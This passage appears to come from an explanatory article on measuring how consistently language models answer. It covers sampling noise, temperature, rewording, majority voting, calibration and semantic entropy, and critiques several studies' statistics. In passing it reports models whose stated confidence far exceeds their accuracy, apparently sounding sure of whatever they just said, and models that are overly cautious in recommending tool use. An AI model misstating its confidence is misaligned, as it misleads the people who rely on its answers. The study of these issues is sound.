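For the cereal question, greedy decoding starts with the definition and answers yes, although the majority answer is no, as in the earlier virus example. This can happen at many points in a long chain. Even if the most probable token had a 90% probability at every step, a 1,000-token greedy chain would have a probability of only about 10<sup>−46</sup>.

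The greedy chain can also be worse than a typical one. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine small reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy changed by up to 15 percentage points and tended to peak at higher temperatures. By contrast, most of the ordinary models that Song and colleagues tested in 2024 usually scored higher with greedy decoding.

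Some hosted reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, probably because developers train and tune these models on sampled reasoning chains, and other temperatures can make a long chain repeat itself or become incoherent. They may instead let users choose how much the model reasons. The tester then can't test greedy decoding or compare temperatures, and has to estimate the answer distribution from repeated runs at the provider's setting.

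Uncontrolled decoding settings can also hide the effects of phrasing. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran one of their judges, a Claude Haiku model, through direct calls and through an agent program that gave them less control over decoding. With the agent program, the judge's verdicts on the same prompt matched less often, and rewording the prompt appeared to matter less.

### Scores on small benchmarks

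Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much scores vary between seeds. They ran the nine models, which had about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times each at a temperature of 0.8. Two of the three problem sets are small. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

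The upper figure of 15 points can't be right if the seeds affect each problem independently. Two runs would then differ in correctness on an average share of 2Ns² of the problems, where N is the number of problems and s is the standard deviation as a fraction. With 30 problems, a standard deviation of 5 points gives 15%, but 15 points gives 135%, which is impossible. The largest standard deviation that independent sampling can produce on 30 problems is about 9 points. A caption for the same results describes "variation" of up to 15%, so the upper figure may be the gap between the best and worst runs.

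Run-to-run variation of even 5 points can mislead. Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed 21 models whose published AIME 2024 scores were based on anywhere from one run to 64. When they retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models that had received extra training, the reported gains were all within the original model's chance variation. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which cuts the standard deviation to about a third of a single run's.

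These results describe averages for small models from early 2025 and don't show which problems had unstable answers.

### Where ReasonBENCH puts the noise

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) is a larger study of repeated runs. It tests 12 models on six tasks, including science problems, coding and writing sonnets. It also tests ten reasoning strategies, such as asking directly, taking a vote or searching a tree of partial solutions, all with GPT-4.1 Nano. It runs most combinations 30 times. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the leading strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

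Potatmitis and colleagues split the variance of the individual scores by source. Differences between tasks, systems and questions explain most of it. "Repeat effects" explain only 1.2% for strategies and 0.6% for models, while 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively, remain unexplained. They conclude that rerun noise does not drive the variance, and treat the unexplained quarter as a puzzle.

Defining "repeat effect" precisely mostly resolves the puzzle. The repeat effect is the amount by which one whole run scores above or below the other runs of the same system on the same task. If a model gets question 12 right and question 40 wrong in one run, then the reverse in the next, with all other answers unchanged, both runs have the same average and the repeat effect is zero. If noise is independent across 100 questions, the variance it causes between run averages is only 1% of its variance in individual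 answers. The tasks have 50 to 109 questions each, so the repeat effect should capture about 1 to 2% of the noise variance in the answers.

The rest of that noise ends up in the remainder. The analysis has already accounted for each system's average on each question, so what is left is mainly the variation between runs on the same question. Token usage, which the analysis adds after the repeat effect, also belongs to this variation, because at that stage it can only explain why one run of a question differed from another. Adding the three parts gives the share of the variance that comes from rerunning:

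| | Repeat effect | Token usage | Unexplained | Total between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 1.2% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 31.7% |
| Models | 0.6% | 0.8% | 26.7% | 28.1% |

The calculation assumes that the analysis fitted a separate average for every combination of system and question. If it did not, the remainder also includes some stable differences between questions. For models, the repeat effect is about what independent noise would produce. For strategies, it is at least twice as large, so something such as a service fault may have shifted whole runs.

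The 12 models scored about 50% on average, so the total variance is roughly 0.25 per answer. If 28% of that comes from rerunning, then when the same model answers the same question twice, one answer is right and the other wrong about 14% of the time. Some of this noise may come from the grading, because another language model judged the answers on one task.

The paper also ranks systems by a score called Run Noise, which is harder to use because the published values don't fit its definition. The score should average at most 1 across equally sampled systems, but the values for the ten strategies average 3.2.

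### Variation at temperature zero

Potatmitis and colleagues also argue that variation at temperature zero rules out token sampling as the main source of instability. They compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on three tasks. Two of the nine strategy-task combinations always gave the same score. In the other seven, scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more.

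The experiment used only GPT-4.1 Nano, which is not a reasoning model, and all three strategies make many calls to it. One strategy also chooses at random which partial solutions to continue, even at temperature zero. Because later prompts contain earlier outputs, a single rounding difference can also change everything that follows. The result is therefore weak evidence about a single long chain from a reasoning model.

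The inference has another weakness, which would remain even with reasoning models. Suppose any small disturbance early in a chain makes the final answer a coin toss. Token sampling alone, rounding alone, or both together would then produce a variance of 0.25. Removing token sampling would leave the variance unchanged, even if sampling had caused nearly all of the disturbances at a temperature of 0.7. The experiment shows that these systems can vary without token sampling, but not how much token sampling contributes when it is on.

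Small changes in the spread are also hard to detect. With 30 runs at each temperature, a standard test for equal variances would miss a halving of the variance more than half the time.

### Incoherence and the noise floor

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

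error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance. The study covers Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question.

One version of incoherence, based on the squared-error measure called the Brier score, has a simple link to disagreement rates. If the model picks one option each time, the variance equals the noise floor for that question, and the total error is twice the probability of a wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, then equals the probability of a correct answer. A model that is right 95% of the time has an incoherence of 95% and a noise floor of 9.5%, while one that is right 10% of the time has an incoherence of 10% and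 a noise floor of 18%. High incoherence means that the model's errors are unsystematic, but its answers can still be stable.

Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in nearly every setting. Hägele and colleagues point out that questions with longer reasoning are also harder. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both bias and variance were higher for questions with longer reasoning, but variance rose faster. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

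For GPQA and for MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the 30 samples used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set. The published variance therefore combines sampling noise with the effect of the examples. Comparing disagreement within and between the ten sets would separate the two. Other parts of the study repeated the same prompt. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose that question because it had one of the highest variances in the set, so it isn't typical.

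For the main multiple-choice results, Claude and the two OpenAI models were asked to state a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that gave 70% and 30% in every run would then have no variance. Asking for a single choice led to similar conclusions.

### What majority voting removes

Majority voting, often called self-consistency, runs several reasoning chains and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. It reduces sampling noise when one answer is clearly ahead but has little effect when two answers are nearly tied, and it doesn't correct a wrong answer that most chains reach.

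Voting can make phrasing effects larger. Suppose a model answers yes 55% of the time under one phrasing and 45% under another.

| Answers per vote | "Yes" wins, first phrasing | "Yes" wins, second phrasing | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 1 point |
| 25 | 69% | 31% | 15 points |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 47 points |

With enough votes, the model would always answer yes to the first phrasing and no to the second. The vote acts like a low temperature on the final answer, so it has the same threshold problem as greedy decoding, but its threshold depends on the whole answer distribution rather than on one chain. For the cereal question, a large vote would return no, the majority answer, while greedy decoding returns yes.

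Averaging over more chains reduces the noise but doesn't shrink the phrasing effect. The yes rates for the two phrasings stay at about 55% and 45%. Wang makes the same distinction for benchmark scores, where averaging keeps the expected score and majority voting changes it. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on GPQA with 320 samples per question from o4-mini. When they averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same.

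Voting across phrasings of a question can give users one consistent answer, but a tester who reports only that answer loses the evidence that the model's answers were inconsistent.

A vote also needs answers that the software can read. In ReasonBENCH, voting could not correct a formatting problem that affected most of the chains, and it scored 0.23, compared with 0.28 for a single chain. After Potamitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the answer-extraction program, voting scored 0.41 and a single chain scored 0.40.

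### Whether more reasoning makes answers steadier

More reasoning could reduce phrasing effects if the model began by restating the question in a standard form, so that different phrasings led to similar chains of thought. It could also increase sampling noise by adding more points at which those chains can diverge. Either effect could occur without the other, and there is little evidence about either.

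Hägele and colleagues split the reasoning chains sampled for each question at that question's median length. The longer half had much higher incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. At equal accuracy, higher incoherence generally means that the answers disagree with each other more. The length itself may not cause the disagreement, because a difficulty partway through a chain may both lengthen it and make its answer less predictable.

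Effects are smaller in experiments that change the amount of reasoning, and any effect is in the opposite direction. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Potatmitis and colleagues varied the effort setting for GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with ten runs per setting. Output grew steadily longer at higher settings, but they found no reliable gain in quality and no fall in variance. Ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate change in variance.

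Asking for less reasoning in the prompt is an even weaker test, because the model may not comply. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy was the same across budgets, but the token counts differed much less than the budgets did.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested the effect of phrasing by comparing five models with and without reasoning on ten pairs of paraphrased moral scenarios. The models gave the same verdict to both versions in 48 of 50 cases without reasoning and in 46 with it. The two extra changes came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1, one each. Sampling noise could easily produce a difference that small, and the paper warns that ten pairs per model give very wide intervals.

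Separating the two kinds of variation requires running several equivalent phrasings repeatedly, both with and without reasoning. Some 2026 studies have parts of this design. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested paraphrased instructions with three repeats on three models and six tasks, but measured the length of the models' reasoning rather than their answers. An instruction to consider multiple approaches made reasoning 3.0 times as long when worded concisely and 6.7 times as long when worded at length. Such differences in length due to wording might also change the noise floor. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models under three prompting conditions, but one condition adds an expert persona and a set method of reasoning, so the prompts are not equivalent phrasings.

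The full design takes only 4,000 calls, covering 500 questions with two phrasings, two repeats, and reasoning on and off. If the excess disagreement has a standard error of 1.3 points in each mode, as in the earlier 500-question example, the difference between modes has a standard error of about 1.8 points. That would give the study 80% power to detect a 5-point change in excess disagreement. The same calls would also show whether reasoning changed the noise floor.

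## When varying answers express uncertainty

Model A answers yes 70% of the time under both phrasings of the virus question, so all the variation in its answers is sampling noise. The model may have no view about viruses, or it may have a stable view, held with 70% confidence, that they are alive. Philosophers call a degree of confidence like this a credence.

### The forced-choice objection

A person who is 70% sure that viruses are alive and must answer yes or no should say yes every time, which gives a 70% chance of being right. Randomly saying yes 70% of the time and no the other 30% would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Uncertainty would therefore not make a sensible speaker's answers vary. According to this objection, model A's answers vary only because the decoder picks tokens at random.

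Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make the same distinction formally. They define a model's credence in an answer separately from how often it gives that answer, and note that a rational agent would always give the answer in which it has the highest credence. They call the assumption that credence and frequency match "sampling faithfulness", and point out that research on sampled answers usually makes this assumption without stating it.

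The objection is right about the individual answers, since the same model would answer yes every time with greedy decoding and one-token answers. But the 70% comes from probabilities that the model computed before the decoder drew from them, and those probabilities could still express a credence.

The way models learn gives some reason to think so. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. Suppose "yes" comes next 70% of the time in situations the model cannot tell apart. Its average penalty is 0.61 if it gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and 1.39 if it gives 99%. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for giving probabilities that match such frequencies.

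Reinforcement learning, which developers often apply afterwards, can instead reward a model for always giving the more probable answer. Suppose yes has a 70% chance of being correct, and the model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Answering yes 70% of the time then earns 0.58 points on average, while always answering yes earns 0.70, as in the forced-choice objection. Such training pushes the model towards the behavior of the sensible speaker, so its answers can all agree even if the evidence supports only 70% confidence.

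### Other explanations for a 70% rate

A model could also answer yes 70% of the time because 70% of the people who wrote its training text would say yes. If most writers repeat the myth that sugar makes children hyperactive and a minority correct it, a model that reproduced this mixture would give both answers without being uncertain itself. This explanation is even harder to rule out for questions of value, because there is no correct answer to check the model's confidence against.

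Some questions call for varying answers. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, give the example of asking a model for the outcome of a fair coin toss. A model that says heads half the time may be quite certain that the coin is fair. Other questions are vague. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The responses mentioned the handover, so the model apparently knew the facts but varied in how it read "in 1920". The earlier dispute over epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty concerned cases like this.

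The rate also depends on the temperature, so a user can change the rate without giving the model any new evidence about viruses. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) concludes that sampled answers could in principle indicate a model's credences at a suitable temperature, but that no known mechanism guarantees that they do. A temperature of 1 is the strongest candidate because pretraining scores the model's probabilities at that setting, though the case for it is weaker if the model has since had other training.

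Developers can also train the answer frequencies directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when agreement among its answers corresponds to correctness. If this works, the frequencies become better measures of confidence, but they still depend on how the developer chose to train the model.

### Calibration

If how often a model gives an answer reflects its confidence, then answers it gives 70% of the time should be right about 70% of the time. A model that meets this standard at every level of confidence is calibrated.

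Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped answers with the same meaning. They then compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 evaluations this way on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions.

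Base models, which have had only pretraining, were almost all well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Many models with further training were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model to find out which training was responsible. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third version also trained on pairs of better and worse responses. This fits the argument about rewards, since imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining and learning from preferences does not.

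Writing out the reasoning first also worsened calibration on mathematics. On school problems, a base model's most common answer was almost always correct but made up well below 100% of its answers, so the answer's frequency understated its reliability. The variation between reasoning chains described in the previous section may come more from slips in individual chains than from doubt about the result.

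These results support the credence view for base models that answer directly. They also count somewhat against the idea that frequencies only copy disagreement among writers, because people rarely disagree about the answers to school mathematics problems. For trivia, calibration cannot distinguish the two views, because a model that copied writers would also be calibrated if most writers were right on 70% of the questions where 70% of them agree. A better test would use common myths, where most writers are wrong.

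Calibration is also measured across a set of questions. Matta and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if its confidence on every question equaled its overall accuracy, even though that confidence would contain no information about any one question. Calibration on science questions therefore makes it more plausible that model A's 70% is a credence about viruses, but cannot establish it.

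Using few repeats can also make a calibrated model look overconfident, because the share of the most common answer is too high on average in small samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one in the sample has an average share of 69% with five repeats, 62% with ten and 56% with 50.

### Stated confidence

A tester can also ask the model how confident it is in an answer. If its stated confidence matched how often it gives that answer, that would be further evidence that both came from the same credence. In most tests the two differ widely, and the answer's frequency is closer to the model's actual accuracy.

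Nan and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of factual search questions. For GPT-4o, the gap was 14 percentage points when they measured confidence by agreement among answers, and 46 points when they asked the model to state its confidence. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gaps were 14 and 28 points. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. On school mathematics, its stated confidence averaged 99%, but only 65% of its answers were right.

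Hobelsberger and colleagues' sampling measure erred in the opposite direction on trivia questions, averaging 38% for a model that was right 51% of the time. Part of this gap arises because the measure averages the similarity between pairs of answers, and two answers match less often than the most common answer occurs. Two of model A's answers, for instance, match only 58% of the time. Even so, the measure scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a single stated confidence.

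Matta and colleagues found a more basic conflict in a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They asked it 1,500 difficult factual questions, 16 times each, and had it state its confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence in the different answers to a question added up to about 600% on average. Credences in competing answers cannot total more than 100%, so these statements cannot all accurately report a single set of credences. A model may have learned to sound sure of whatever answer it has just given.

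### Semantic entropy and errors that repeat

Most practical work on sampled answers is meant to predict errors and involves no claim about belief. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting hallucinations in a 2024 article in *Nature*. It is based on the idea that a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will often make up a different answer each time. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but doesn't identify its cause.

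Simple counts of answers also predict errors fairly well. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave 130 prompts to two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. In a comparison of a random wrong majority answer with a random correct one, the wrong one had more varied repeats between 64% (GPT-4o) and 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time. Semantic entropy did about as well because, as Arana and colleagues acknowledge, the two measures are practically identical for the short answers they used. Their best result, 96% on prompts with formatting rules, overstates how well variation predicts errors. The recorded "answer" on those prompts was whether the response followed the rule, so the measure of variation already included the grade.

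None of these methods detects an error that a model makes on every run. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy ranked errors above correct answers 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent. That failure follows almost directly from the definition, because an answer whose meaning never varies has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can have less.

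Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity scored lower on self-consistent errors (75% to 86%) than on varying errors (86% to 96%). Different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

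Newer models show the same problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on graduate-level science questions when more than 80% of its answers agreed, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong less than 20% of the time. The 48% figure is not very precise, because students on a graduate course submitted the runs and nobody recorded the exact model versions. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

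Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes errors more uniform. Two Qwen3 models answered each problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6, with reasoning on and off, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On the graduate-level science questions, it rose from 65% to 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes got different problems wrong. But the rate still rose when the analysis was limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

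A false belief should produce the same wrong answer in every run. To establish that the model holds one, the tester also has to reword the question, reorder any options, and still get that answer.

### A claim and its negation

Credences also have to be consistent with each other. If a model is 70% confident that a virus is alive, it should be 30% confident that a virus is not alive.

Matta and colleagues tested a related rule with two-step questions, such as where the author of a particular novel was born. The second step alone should be easier than the whole question, because the model is given the author's name. But on 31% of questions, the Qwen model's most common answer made up a smaller share of its answers when the model was given the answer to the first step. The researchers count these cases as violations of the laws of probability.

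That number is hard to interpret for two reasons. With only 16 runs behind each share, chance alone would produce an apparent violation 42% of the time if both true shares were 70%. A coherent speaker could also show the pattern. Someone who wrongly believes that Smith wrote the novel, and knows that Smith was born in Leeds, will confidently answer "Leeds" when asked where the novel's author was born. If the tester then names the real author, Jones, they may not know where Jones was born.

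A claim and its negation make a cleaner test, because a coherent model's two yes rates must add up to 100%. Suppose a model answers yes 50% of the time to "Is it true that a virus is alive?" and 10% of the time to "Is it false that a virus is alive?" The rates add up to only 60%. One possible cause is a preference for the word "no". If L<sub>claim</sub> and L<sub>negation</sub> are the log-odds of yes for the two questions, and the preference shifts both by the same amount, then

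credence (in log-odds) = (L<sub>claim</sub> − L<sub>negation</sub>) / 2

word preference = (L<sub>claim</sub> + L<sub>negation</sub>) / 2

In the example, the odds of yes are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9. The formulas give a credence of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) and a preference for "no" that divides the odds of yes by three in both questions.

An ordinary test of phrasing effects can go wrong in two ways here. Under one wording, 50% of the model's answers imply that a virus is alive, and under the other, 90% do, so the test would find a large phrasing effect even though the model's credence is 75% throughout. If the tester used only "Is a virus alive?" and "Are viruses living things?", the preference for "no" would lower both yes rates equally. The test would then find no phrasing effect, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model is evenly split.

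Dong, Hu and colleagues used reversed wordings in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (October 2026) to separate these causes in judgments about when to act. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is a wise choice. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to 3, and "yes" is correct for any score above zero. For each model, they fitted a curve to the rate of "yes" answers across scores and found the score at which the curve crosses 50%. If that score is above zero, the model says "yes" less often than it should.

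Dong and colleagues found a crossing point above zero for 18 of the 21 models with a reliable estimate, and nearly all the models they tested remained cautious under five rephrasings. This caution could come from a belief that tools are less helpful than they are, or from a preference for answering "no". They then reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant using it. A preference for "no" makes a model look cautious under the normal wording and eager under the reversed one. Averaging the two crossing points removes the effect of this preference, and half the difference between them measures it.

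For four of the 16 models in this test (three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B), the caution was mostly a preference for answering "no". This preference shifted the crossing point by 3 to 4 points, and without it the crossing point was within one point of zero. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because shifts that large put the crossing points near or beyond the ends of the scale. The other 12 models remained cautious after the correction for answer-word bias.

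A reversed question can also fail because the model overlooks the reversal. A model that ignored the word "false" would answer yes to both virus questions if it believed viruses were alive, and so appear to favor "yes". Questions with obvious answers can distinguish the two problems. A model that ignores "false" will answer yes to "Is it false that Paris is in France?" and no to "Is it false that Paris is in Spain?", while a model that merely favors "yes" should not get both wrong. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options serves the same purpose as reversing a yes-or-no question.

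### Four combinations of noise and phrasing effect

The table shows what a tester can say after repeating several equivalent phrasings.

| | Small phrasing effect | Large phrasing effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Low sampling noise** | The model has a settled answer, which may be wrong. | The model has a settled answer to each phrasing but no single answer to the question (model B). |
| **High sampling noise** | The model has no settled answer, but its answer distribution is stable and may express uncertainty (model A). | The model has neither a settled answer nor a single degree of confidence. |

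A model's place in the table depends on the decoding setting. If model A answers with a single token, a temperature of 0.2 would move it to the top row, because it would say yes 99% of the time. Greedy decoding can also move a model from the bottom left to the top right by turning a small phrasing effect into a complete reversal.

When noise and phrasing effect are both small, the tester can say the model believes the answer, in the limited sense used here. That doesn't mean the model is certain or the answer is true. A model trained to always give its best guess would produce the same pattern at 70% confidence, and so would a model with a self-consistent error that survives rewording. At least one phrasing should reverse the meaning of "yes", since a strong preference for one word could also produce unanimous answers.

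If a model answers yes in 70% of samples and rewording the question has little effect, the safest description is that rate, reported with the temperature. Calling it 70% confidence requires more evidence. The question should be clear and have a correct answer, the model should be calibrated on similar questions at the same setting, and it should answer yes to the negation about 30% of the time. A matching stated confidence would help, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against this interpretation because stated confidence is so unreliable.

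Low noise with a large phrasing effect is the clearest sign of inconsistency. Before reporting it, the tester has to check that the phrasings mean the same thing and that a preference for one answer word doesn't explain the reversal. If such a preference does explain it, the model still gives contradictory answers, but because of a general habit rather than a changed belief about viruses.

The hot dog questions, with yes rates of 80% and 40%, have both high noise and a large phrasing effect. The average rate is 60%, but it depends on which phrasings the tester chose. At most, the tester can report a yes rate between 40% and 80%, depending on the wording. The model may well be uncertain whether a hot dog is a sandwich, but no single probability describes its uncertainty.
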